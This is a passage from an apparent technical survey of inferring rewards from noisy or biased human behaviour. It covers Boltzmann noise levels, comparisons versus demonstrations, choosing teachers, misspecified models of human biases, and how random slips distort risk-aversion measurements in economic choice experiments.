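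| β | Gain from the best comparison | Gain from a free order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 3 | 0.72 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 5 | 0.94 bits | 1.66 bits |

At β = 1 the diner orders a neutral dish about 80% of the time, and the learner learns nothing from those orders. A comparison can avoid this by leaving out the neutral dishes. At β = 5 the diner orders the preferred dish 87% of the time, so one order is usually enough to reveal the diner's taste. If the learner uses a comparison, it should offer hot against bland at β = 1 but hot against sweet at β = 5, because each answer then fits two of the four tastes.

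Comparisons also have an advantage that does not depend on noise. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a perfectly rational demonstration implies a preference for the demonstrated path over each alternative. The demonstration does not rank two inferior paths, as a comparison can.

The best type of feedback also depends on the task. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, 2025) trained simulated agents on six kinds of error-free feedback in ten environments. Judgments about groups of similar states and actions generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task.

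Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. To separate the two uses of β, they tested all four combinations of a correct or default β for choosing questions and for interpreting answers. The correct β was especially important for choosing questions. A learner that assumes the same β for everything doesn't account for this person's comparisons being far more reliable than the demonstrations. If it does ask for a comparison, the default β is too low, but this does little harm.

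The pattern changed when the assumed β was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. The learner still mostly chose demonstrations, the most reliable feedback, but treated them as less noisy than they were. In this case, the correct β mattered more for interpreting the answers. These results are evidence against the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and refining the reward with comparisons.

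The calculations treat all questions as equally hard to answer. Ghosal and colleagues note that comparisons may be much easier to answer than demonstrations, so accounting for this difference could strengthen the case for comparisons.

### Seven people with slippery controls

Ghosal and colleagues then recruited seven people aged 21 to 58. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on screen. To make the demonstrations hard, the researchers had the game advance six steps per second and the marker keep sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key. The comparisons had no time limit, and participants could see how many steps each path spent on each color.

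The learner fitted β̂ on a participant's feedback for four rewards and then inferred the fifth. Repeating this for every reward gave five trials per participant and 35 in total. The table shows whether regret differed between the fitted β̂ and the default β̂ of 1.

| Feedback used | Result of fitting | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no significant difference | 0.34 |
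| Learner chooses between the two | lower regret | 0.0001 |

Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so a fitted β̂ had little to correct. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback.

The p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The study's error bars are calculated as if the 35 trials were independent, but they aren't, because each person did five trials that share calibration data. If the significance tests also assume independence, their p-values are too small. Even if fitting had helped all seven participants, a sign test that counts each person once would give a p-value of 0.016.

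The study shows that the method can work with real human mistakes. It cannot show how often people are noisier in demonstrations than in comparisons, because the experimenters designed the controls to create that difference. Participants also gave all their demonstrations first, so practice may have improved their comparisons.

### The limits of calibration

The method's main limitation is that it requires a person to pursue a reward the experimenter already knows. Ghosal and colleagues describe this as having to "incept" a reward into a person's head, and say it may be difficult outside settings such as games and driving simulators. People may also be more or less careful when pursuing points on a screen than when pursuing things they actually want.

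Another problem is that β depends on the units of reward. Choices reveal only the product of β and the value gap, so a β measured in game points applies to a real decision only if the decision's value in points is known. In the simulations, every reward has the same overall size, so β transfers from one reward to the next. But there is no known way to convert a commuter's preference for scenery into game points. One alternative is to infer β together with the unknown reward, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does by assuming that β depends on known features of the situation.

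People's reliability relative to one another is easier to measure. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, do this by asking several teachers the same question many times. If one teacher picks the better option 73% of the time and another 88%, the log odds are about 1 and 2, so the second teacher's β is about twice the first's. Finding either teacher's true β also requires knowing the difference in value between the two options.

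They tested this with two simulated teachers whose β values were 0.01 and 1. The estimates of β had a mean squared error of 0.061, which they consider accurate. But they rescaled the estimates so that the larger was always 1, which leaves most of the error in the smaller one. The typical error in that estimate is at least 0.25, when the true value is 0.01.

Their case study on testing vaccines for COVID-19 shows how easy it is to get the units wrong. It treats medical tests as teachers and gives antigen tests a β of 1.32. When two outcomes differ in value by 1, such a test is right 79% of the time, which is plausible. But the listed values of the best and worst patient outcomes differ by 7.5, and for that difference the same β implies only one error in about 20,000 tests. Unless the simulation rescales the values, its antigen test is far more accurate than a real one.

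### Choosing whom to ask

If the learner knows each teacher's β, it can also choose whom to ask, and a less reliable teacher is sometimes the better choice. Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, but not whether the gap is 0.1 or 2. A perfect teacher picks A either way, but a teacher with β = 1 picks A 52% of the time if the gap is 0.1 and 88% of the time if it is 2. The learner can therefore estimate the gap from how often this teacher picks B.

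Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, tested a learner that chooses which teacher to ask, using 21 simulated teachers whose β ranged from 0 to 4. The learner had to infer how much cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options matter in a restaurant. At each of 100 steps, it chose the teacher whose answer should improve its estimate most. This worked better than always asking the teacher with the highest β, asking one at random or always asking one with β = 1. The learner tended to ask reliable teachers first, to find out which option was better, and noisier ones later, to find out by how much.

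However, these noisier teachers were not very noisy. The weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so a reward gap of 15 between two options was ordinary. At that gap, the least reliable teacher with a β above zero (β = 0.2) would choose correctly 95% of the time.

Freedman and colleagues penalize each question and let the learner decide at every step whether to ask a teacher or act on what it knows. In their main test, the learner recommends research papers and can consult professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. It earned more than learners that asked questions only during a fixed initial period. But those learners relied on the professor with a β of 0.01, who would choose correctly only 52% of the time even when one option was worth 7 more than the other. The test therefore exaggerates the adaptive method's advantage over a sensible fixed schedule. In the vaccine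 study, giving out vaccines at random without testing earned slightly more than the adaptive method, though it could not identify the best vaccine.

A learner that uses a teacher's mistakes to measure a reward gap needs to know β, because a wrong β̂ rescales every gap it infers. Barnett and colleagues assume that every teacher's β is known. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) makes the same assumption. It selects questions and teachers together and gives each teacher a separate β for each category of question.

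The source of the noise also affects whether choosing questions carefully helps. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) compared simulated people who sometimes answered wrongly with others whose underlying preferences varied from one question to the next. A Bayesian learner that chose its questions did best with the first group but had no consistent advantage with the second. When the variation shrank over time, choosing questions helped only if the variation was fairly small.

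## Simulated demonstrators whose biases are treated as noise

In simulations, a learner that treats a strong systematic bias as Boltzmann noise can end up with a worse estimate of the reward than it had before observing any behavior. Giving the learner a rough description of the kind of bias often prevents much of this loss. Small biases usually do little damage. But no learner can identify the bias from behavior alone, and methods that add assumptions to learn it have brought only modest gains.

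Researchers study this question with simulated people because they can't choose which biases a volunteer has and don't know the volunteer's true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people what they want doesn't reliably reveal their true reward, because their answers may be biased too. In a simulation, the researcher sets both the reward and the bias, and so can compare the inferred reward with the true one.

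### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

A perfect planner acts on values that satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. A program can solve the equation by *value iteration*. It starts with a guess for V, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the new V, and repeats until the values stop changing.

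Chan and colleagues create biased demonstrators by changing one part of this equation at a time:

| Bias | Change to the equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | a smaller γ, or only h rounds of value iteration | at γ = 0.5, a reward of 10 five steps away counts as 0.3, compared with 9.5 at γ = 0.99 |
| Optimism | replace P with a probability proportional to P · exp(ω · [r + γV(s′)]) | at ω = 1, a 50% chance of getting 1 instead of 0 seems like 73% |
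| Illusion of control | replace P with a probability proportional to Pⁿ | at n = 2, an 80% chance that a move succeeds seems like 94% |

A negative ω produces a pessimist. They also simulated hyperbolic discounting, a distorted perception of gains and losses, and the extremal bias described in the previous section, and included a Boltzmann chooser for comparison. The other demonstrators always take the action that looks best to them, so their errors are entirely systematic.

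### Worse than keeping the prior

The main test used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states carried a reward, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the exact posterior. Chan and colleagues scored the posterior by its *log loss*, the −log of the probability it gives to the true reward. The log loss is 4.16 if the learner keeps a uniform prior over the 64 candidates, 0.69 if it gives the true reward a probability of 50%, and zero if it is certain of the true reward.

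When the learner assumed a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, its log loss was far higher than with the correct model and could be higher than the prior's. The choice of model mattered much more than which bias the demonstrator had. A simulated driving task gave the same result.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem on a 5-by-5 grid with one reward near the demonstrator and another farther away. A myopic demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the near reward and walks to it. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the near reward is not much smaller than the far one, because otherwise a Boltzmann chooser would not walk to it.

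A simplified version shows how large the error can be. Suppose the near cell is two steps away and the far cell is six. Each is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all 25 combinations are equally likely. The demonstrator takes the near cell if it is worth more than 0 and otherwise walks on to the far one. The learner sees one choice. Its Boltzmann model compares the rewards in the two cells and ignores how far away they are.

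| Learner | Average log loss over all 25 rewards | Probability of the truth if near = 1 and far = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the prior | 3.22 | 4% |
| Boltzmann, β̂ = 10 | 6.66 | less than 1 in 100 trillion |
| Boltzmann, β̂ = 1 | 3.20 | 0.4% |
| Boltzmann, β̂ = 0.5 | 3.13 | 1.5% |
| Correct model of myopia | 2.72 | 5% |

The learner with β̂ = 10 does better than the prior for 14 of the 25 rewards and worse for six, those where the near cell is worth something but less than the far one. In those six cases it is so confident in the wrong answer that its average is twice as bad as the prior's. Lowering β̂ to 0.5, which is close to the best single value, removes this damage. But the learner still treats the choice as weak evidence against the far cell, although the choice gives no evidence about that cell.

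The learner doesn't need to know the exact horizon. It draws the same conclusions here if it assumes any horizon from two to five steps, because the demonstrator would see only the near cell in each case. Similarly, in the random environments, Chan and colleagues found that a learner that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength had, in many cases, a much lower log loss than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even confusing the two kinds of myopia, a short horizon and a low γ, was better than assuming noise. However, these comparisons used a fixed β of 10. A fitted β would have done better, since Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting recovers part of the loss for myopia.

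### When a bias reveals more than perfect behavior

Chan and colleagues also gave the learner the correct model of each demonstrator. When the learner saw enough steps, every type of bias except the distorted perception of gains and losses led to a lower log loss than perfect planning at one or more strengths. Chan and colleagues had expected the perfect planner to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps, the most informative demonstrator was an optimist with ω = 3.16.

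The "illusion of control" came next, with n = 0.1, although this setting is really the opposite bias, since it makes an 80% chance of success seem like 53%. The comparison used the best strength of each bias, so it doesn't imply that a typical bias helps. Many settings made inference harder, especially extreme ones.

A bias can help reward inference because a perfect planner often behaves the same way under different rewards. In one grid, the perfect planner detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a closer reward is worth 1 or 0. A demonstrator who looks only five steps ahead goes to the closer reward if it is worth 1, so this demonstrator's path gives evidence of the closer reward's value.

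The driving task works the same way. A simulated driver tries to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The four candidate rewards differ in how much weight they give to speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner is given this number. Besides the Bayesian learner, Chan and colleagues tested a method that finds a single set of reward weights. They scored these weights by how closely their direction matched that of the true weights, with 1 being a perfect match.

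| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss of the Bayesian learner | Match of the single estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 |

With four equally likely rewards, the prior has a log loss of 1.386, so the learner gained almost nothing from the driver with the longest horizon. That driver merged similarly under all four rewards, while the more myopic drivers swerved off the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed. The log losses are consistent with a horizon of 3 splitting the four rewards into two pairs (log 2 = 0.693) and a horizon of 5 separating one reward from the other three (¾ · log 3 = 0.824).

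Chan and colleagues explain the general pattern with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the demonstrator's policy would reduce uncertainty about the reward:

I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

H is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty before seeing the policy, and the second is the average uncertainty left after seeing it. Suppose one action is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the other is worth 0. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, so the policy carries no information about which of the four values is correct. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, respectively, so the policy identifies the value exactly.

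This is an upper limit on what a learner could infer. A real learner sees a finite number of choices, and it would need about 200 to distinguish a worth of 3 from a worth of 4 at odds of 20 to 1. It must also know β. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act myopically when demonstrating a task to a robot, but this would help only if the robot had a good model of the resulting behavior.

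### When small biases cause small errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that in the worst case, a nearly correct model of the demonstrator leads to a badly wrong reward. They proved that for any data set of continuous actions, such as steering angles, one can construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the learner's model but causes this failure. This demonstrator slightly too strongly favors the exact angles that appear in the data. The preference covers such narrow ranges that it barely changes the overall behavior, but every observation falls inside them. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

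Their positive result requires the log probability of every action to be *strongly concave* in the reward's parameters, which means that it curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error then has a limit:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ* is the true parameter vector and θ̂ is the inferred one. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real behavior and the behavior the learner's model predicts under the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

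The bound has a short proof when data is unlimited. The average log likelihood peaks at θ̂ and curves downward by at least c, so it is at least (c/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² lower at θ* than at θ̂. D measures how far the true reward's predictions fall short of perfect ones, and no candidate can predict better than perfectly, so this drop is at most D. This proof needs the condition only for the learner's model. Hong and colleagues also impose it on the demonstrator, and their proof has a gap because it evaluates one average as if the demonstrator had pursued the inferred reward.

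The condition rules out some ordinary planning problems. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up falls and then rises again as θ grows, so its logarithm can't curve downward everywhere.

Even when the condition holds, the bound allows serious mistakes. The commuter with the faulty app truly prefers the river road by 1, but the learner infers a preference of 0.55 for the highway, a squared error of 2.4. The divergence is 0.291 and c is about 0.197 for gaps between −1 and 1, so the bound is 2.96, and the learner stays within it despite getting the preference backwards. Since the bound applies to the squared error, halving the divergence reduces the bound on the error itself by only about 30%.

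Hong and colleagues derive further bounds on D for particular biases, but these can be very loose. For example, the bound is 1,200 when there are five actions, rewards go up to 3, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 while the demonstrator uses 0.9. The evidence that ordinary biases do limited harm therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

The first experiments used three 8-by-4 grids with a distant goal worth 3 and a closer stopping point worth 1. The learner inferred the goal's worth, which could lie between 1 and 4. Some demonstrators underestimated the 30% chance that a move would go astray, while others discounted the future too heavily. In all three grids, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred worth. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the learner infers where the pad is. The simulated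 players misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. The learner's model of the human mixed this network with a near-optimal player. As the network's share grew, the error in the inferred location fell, and there was no sign that a small modeling error could produce a very inaccurate estimate.

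This test favored the learner because each improved model contained the exact policy it was meant to approximate. If the network's share is α, the divergence can't exceed log(1/α), which is only 2.3 at a share of 10%. Researchers who improve a model of real people have no such guarantee.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two sets of results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues gradually increased each bias from zero, while Chan and colleagues included strong biases. On the grids, Hong and colleagues' biased players also chose with Boltzmann noise at the level the learner assumed, so the learner's model was wrong only about the bias. Chan and colleagues' biased demonstrators made no random errors, and the learner, with a β̂ of 10, treated each systematic error as strong evidence about the reward.

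Hong and colleagues' bound also depends on β̂. For a choice between two options, c is the smallest value of β̂² · p · (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one option. If the gap between the options can be as large as 3, the factor 2/c is 44 at β̂ = 1 and about 200 billion at β̂ = 10. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about a learner like the one Chan and colleagues tested. Neither study fitted β to the demonstrator's behavior. In the two-cell example, fitting β was enough to bring the learner's log loss slightly below the prior's.

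The studies also measured different kinds of error. Squared distance depends only on the learner's best estimate, and it can't exceed a limit set by the range of candidates. Log loss has no upper limit and depends on the probability the learner gives the true reward. Two learners with the same best estimate can give the true reward probabilities of 1 in 1,000 (log loss 6.9) and 1 in 100 trillion (log loss 32). This difference matters if the learner uses its confidence to decide when to stop asking questions.

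### Why behavior alone cannot reveal the bias

If knowing the type of bias is so useful, a learner might try to infer it along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. Many pairs produce the same behavior. For example, a commuter who takes the highway every day might have any of these:

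| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| prefers the highway | chooses the better road |
| prefers the river road | wrongly believes that it is closed |
| prefers the river road | always chooses the worse road |
| has no preference | takes the highway whatever the reward |

Every reward fits any behavior if the planner outputs that behavior regardless of the reward. Observing the person in more situations doesn't solve the problem, because a reward with its sign reversed, paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it receives, predicts the same behavior in every situation as the original pair.

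Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject one in which the person never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the person's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Adding a few lines to that program gives a complete explanation without mistakes, in which the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always maximizes immediate reward.

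The reversed pair is also nearly as simple as the true one, because it adds only two minus signs. The true explanation probably needs a longer program than the trivial one, since it must specify which parts of the behavior are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and leave it as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

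People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what behavior is reasonable) that they can't have learned from observation alone. An algorithm that infers rewards from behavior needs such assumptions too.

### Learning the bias with extra assumptions

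Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two methods, each with an assumption that might be enough to learn a demonstrator's biases. One assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks, and the other assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Both also assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in all similar tasks.

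The planner in both methods is a neural network whose structure resembles value iteration. Because one can calculate how a small change in the reward affects the network's output, the learner can adjust the reward until the predicted policy matches the observed one. The first method trains the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then keeps it fixed while inferring the rewards of 1,000 others. The second method starts by training the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the unknown rewards together.

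Shah and colleagues simulated 12 demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. Six took the action that looked best to them: one optimal, one myopic, one overconfident, one underconfident and two hyperbolic discounters. The other six planned in the same ways but with Boltzmann noise in their choice of actions. The score was the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the average score for each group of six.

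| Learner's planner | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal behavior | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann behavior | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned starting from optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behavior | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave better overall averages than assuming one, but much of the advantage came from handling both noisy and noise-free demonstrators. A designer who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy could choose the better of the first two rows each time and average 85.7. Learning the planner from known rewards improved on that average by about four points, and learning it without known rewards improved on it by less than one.

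The neural network also introduced errors. For the noise-free demonstrators, an exact planner that ignored their biases scored about nine points higher than either learned network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from these errors outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. When they adjusted the network and the rewards together without first training the network on optimal behavior, the average score fell to about 3%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

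### Attempts from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods build in a specific theory of how people plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who notice only some of the objects around them and plan as if the rest did not exist. Whether a driver notices an object depends on how useful the object is for planning and on the driver's personal biases, such as a tendency to overlook ice. Given the true reward, the method recovered several of these biases well. A tendency to overlook parked cars was harder to detect, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that even a biased driver usually notices them.

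Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard IRL could imitate a driver who overlooks ice. They gave it the true reward and let it fit β, a lapse rate, the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice between traffic cones. The fitted driver was still much noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A researcher could notice that this model was wrong, unlike in the case of the commuter's faulty app. Banerjee and colleagues leave the harder problem of inferring the bias and the reward together to future work.

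A demonstrator's errors may also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning. It points out that earlier methods for modeling human errors assume a policy that stays the same over time.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from real people. Fifty-two people crossed a road in one simulated task, and 47 overtook cars on a highway in another. The method infers one reward together with several policies that look different distances ahead, then estimates which distances best explain a person's choices in each situation. It predicted 65% of actions correctly in the first task and 72% in the second, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard IRL method.

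The two methods inferred fairly similar rewards, even though one predicted people's actions better. Their rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 in the first task and 0.86 in the second, not far from the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. This is probably because Kim and colleagues fix the reward before they estimate how far ahead people look in each situation, so that estimate can't correct the reward. We also can't tell from accuracy which reward is closer to the truth, since a network that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted 69% and 79% of them correctly in the two tasks.

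## Economic choice experiments in which noise was mistaken for preference

Economists also infer preferences from noisy choices, usually with far more human subjects than IRL researchers have. Their experiments mostly consist of single choices between gambles or payments, and the instructions state the chance of every outcome, so the researcher has less need to guess what people believe or how far ahead they plan. Random mistakes can still look like preferences.

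### Measuring risk aversion with a list of gambles

A person who prefers a safe option to a riskier one with the same average payoff is *risk averse*. Economists often assume that people value a gamble by its *expected utility*, the average utility of its possible payoffs, and that the utility of a payoff x is

u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ), or log x if ρ = 1

At ρ = 0 the person is *risk neutral* and cares only about the average payoff. Risk aversion grows with ρ. The researcher wants to infer ρ, just as IRL tries to infer the reward.

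A common way to measure ρ is a *multiple price list*, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, used two such lists of ten rows each. Every gamble has two equally likely payoffs. On the first list, the safer gamble always pays 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The riskier one pays 5 or 60 on the first row, and its larger payoff rises to 220 by the last row.

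A careful person starts with the safer gamble and switches once. A risk-neutral person switches at row 3, where the riskier gamble pays 5 or 80 and its average first exceeds 40. On the second list the larger prize grows more slowly at first, so the same person switches at row 6. The usual measure of risk aversion is the number of safe choices.

### How slips can look like caution

Suppose the risk-neutral person sometimes lapses, and so picks at random with probability e on each row. On the first list the safer gamble is better on two rows and the riskier one on eight. The expected number of safe choices is

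2 × (1 − e/2) + 8 × e/2 = 2 + 3e

The person can slip toward safety on eight rows and toward risk on only two. With lapses on 20% of rows, the average is 2.6 safe choices instead of 2, so this person seems slightly risk averse. Someone who picked at random on every row would average five. Slips therefore move the average toward five, and whether they add or remove safe choices depends on where a careful person would switch.

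| Person | List | No lapses | Lapses on 20% of rows | Lapses on 50% of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral (ρ = 0) | First | 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Risk neutral (ρ = 0) | Second | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mildly risk averse (ρ = 0.3) | First | 3 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Mildly risk averse (ρ = 0.3) | Second | 7 | 6.6 | 6 |

Carelessness makes the mildly risk-averse person look more risk averse on the first list and less risk averse on the second. If people with low scores on cognitive tests make careless choices more often, they will seem to dislike risk on the first list and like it on the second, even if everyone has the same ρ.

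Andersson and colleagues found this pattern. Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults aged 18 to 80 to take part online. In May 2008, 2,334 people completed the first experiment, and 1,396 of them completed the second a year later. They also had ten minutes to solve 20 visual puzzles, which served as the measure of cognitive ability. The 2013 working paper by Andersson and colleagues reports these correlations between puzzle scores and safe choices, leaving out people who chose the same side on every row:

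| Sample | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who did that list (1,756 and 1,142 people) | −0.073 | +0.114 |
| The 905 people who did both | −0.120 | +0.084 |

All four correlations are statistically significant but small. Participants whose puzzle score was one standard deviation higher made, on average, about 0.14 fewer safe choices on the first list and 0.14 to 0.2 more on the second.

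The change of sign means that the design of the list can reverse the apparent correlation, but it doesn't prove that the true correlation is zero. To estimate the true correlation, Andersson and colleagues fitted a model to both lists together and let the noise level depend on the puzzle score. In this model, people with higher scores had less noise, and their risk aversion did not differ significantly from other people's. When the model instead gave everyone the same noise level, which is the same mistake as using one β̂ for several noise levels, people with lower scores seemed more risk averse.

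Independent slips are one possible explanation. Another is that some people switch near the middle of any list because the layout suggests it, which would be a systematic error. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that both explanations fit the results of earlier experiments with lists. Both also predict the reversal they found, so it can't show which is right.

Earlier studies of Germans, Chilean high school graduates and trainee truckers had found that people with low cognitive ability were more risk averse. Andersson and colleagues argue that these studies used lists on which noise inflates measured risk aversion. They also point to a study by Sousa that used six lists, half biased in each direction, and found no relationship between cognitive ability and risk aversion. Whether people dislike risk or make mistakes matters for policy. Encouraging people to invest in the stock market may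 harm those who avoid it because they dislike risk, but clearer financial products could help those who avoid it by mistake.

### When a more cautious person seems less cautious

A researcher can try to separate noise from preference by applying the Boltzmann formula, which economists call *logit*, to expected utilities. This can fail because the probability of choosing the safer gamble in such a model need not rise with risk aversion, as Apesteguia and Ballester showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018).

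Row 3 of the first Danish list illustrates this. The table's middle column uses expected utility with Boltzmann noise (β = 1) and payoffs in crowns. The last column uses Apesteguia and Ballester's alternative, explained below.

| Risk aversion ρ | Chance of the safer gamble, noise in utility | Chance of the safer gamble, noise in ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 34% |
| 0.19 | 65% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 86% |
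| 1 | 66% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 52% | 99.99% |

With noise in utility, the chance of a safe choice rises to about 80% as ρ increases and then falls back toward one half, because ρ affects the size of utility differences as well as their sign. At a high ρ, the formula makes all the utilities so similar that the gap between the gambles nearly disappears, and a Boltzmann chooser picks almost at random. A wrong scale is harmless when it multiplies all value gaps by the same factor, but here the scale changes with ρ, the parameter the researcher is trying to infer.

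A person who takes the safer gamble 66% of the time could therefore have a ρ of about 0.19 or a ρ of 1. Choices on other rows can distinguish these two values. On row 6, where the riskier gamble pays 5 or 110, the model predicts a safe choice less than 1% of the time at ρ = 0.19 and 62% of the time at ρ = 1. But at ρ = 3 it predicts a safe choice nearly 50% of the time on every row, so an extremely cautious person looks like someone who chooses at random.

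Apesteguia and Ballester show that models of impatience have the same problem. Suppose a person chooses between 10 tomorrow and 15 the day after, discounts each day by a factor γ, and makes Boltzmann choices with β = 1. The earlier payment is worth γ · (10 − 15γ) more to them than the later one. This difference is 1.25 both at γ = 1/2 and at γ = 1/6, so the person takes the earlier payment 78% of the time with either discount factor. An IRL method that infers a discount factor from Boltzmann choices can face the same ambiguity.

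Their remedy is to put the randomness into the preference itself. In a *random parameter model*, the person's ρ varies from one choice to the next, and the person always picks the gamble that is better under the current ρ. The two gambles on row 3 are equally good at a ρ of about 0.13, so the person chooses the safer one whenever the current ρ is higher than that. If ρ varies according to a logistic distribution around a typical value, then

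P(safer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · (ρ − 0.13)))

Here ρ is the typical value, and a larger κ means less variation. The table uses κ = 5. For any κ, the probability rises steadily with ρ.

This works only if each pair of gambles has a single value of ρ at which the preference switches. The researcher must also pick a utility formula and a distribution for ρ. The model attributes every inconsistency to a change in taste, so it cannot account for slips. On the first row of the second Danish list, the safer gamble pays 25 or 45 and the riskier one pays 5 or 40. No ρ makes the riskier gamble better, so the model gives it a probability of zero, and one careless click would contradict the model. Researchers can avoid this by adding a lapse probability.

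In their working paper, Andersson and colleagues instead kept the noise in utility but divided each difference in expected utility by the utility difference between the best and worst payoffs in that choice. This correction also makes the chance of a safe choice on row 3 rise with ρ.

### What the time taken to decide reveals

These models differ in where they put the randomness, but both fix the shape of the noise in advance. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses response times to avoid this assumption.

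Choice frequencies alone don't show which option has the higher average utility. Suppose a person chooses A over B in 60 of 100 trials. If A's utility is higher by 1 in each of those trials and B's is higher by 3 in each of the other 40, B's average utility is higher by 0.6. The Boltzmann model rules this out only because it assumes that the noise is symmetric.

Response times help show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, because people tend to decide slowly when the two seem almost equally good. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, note that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) found that choices were slowest where its model predicted indifference. In choices between money now and money later, Chabris and coauthors estimated nearly the same discount rates from response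 times alone as from the choices.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that a larger margin leads to a faster decision, and that the noise averages out to zero. Let p be the share of trials in which the person chooses A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices made within t seconds. They proved that A has at least as high an average utility as B if

p · F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_B(t) for every t

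In other words, whatever time limit one sets, the decisions made within it must include at least as many choices of A as of B. The following two people both choose A 60 times out of 100:

| Time limit | First person, A and B choices | Second person, A and B choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 and 5 | 5 and 25 |
| 2 seconds | 40 and 20 | 25 and 35 |
| None | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |

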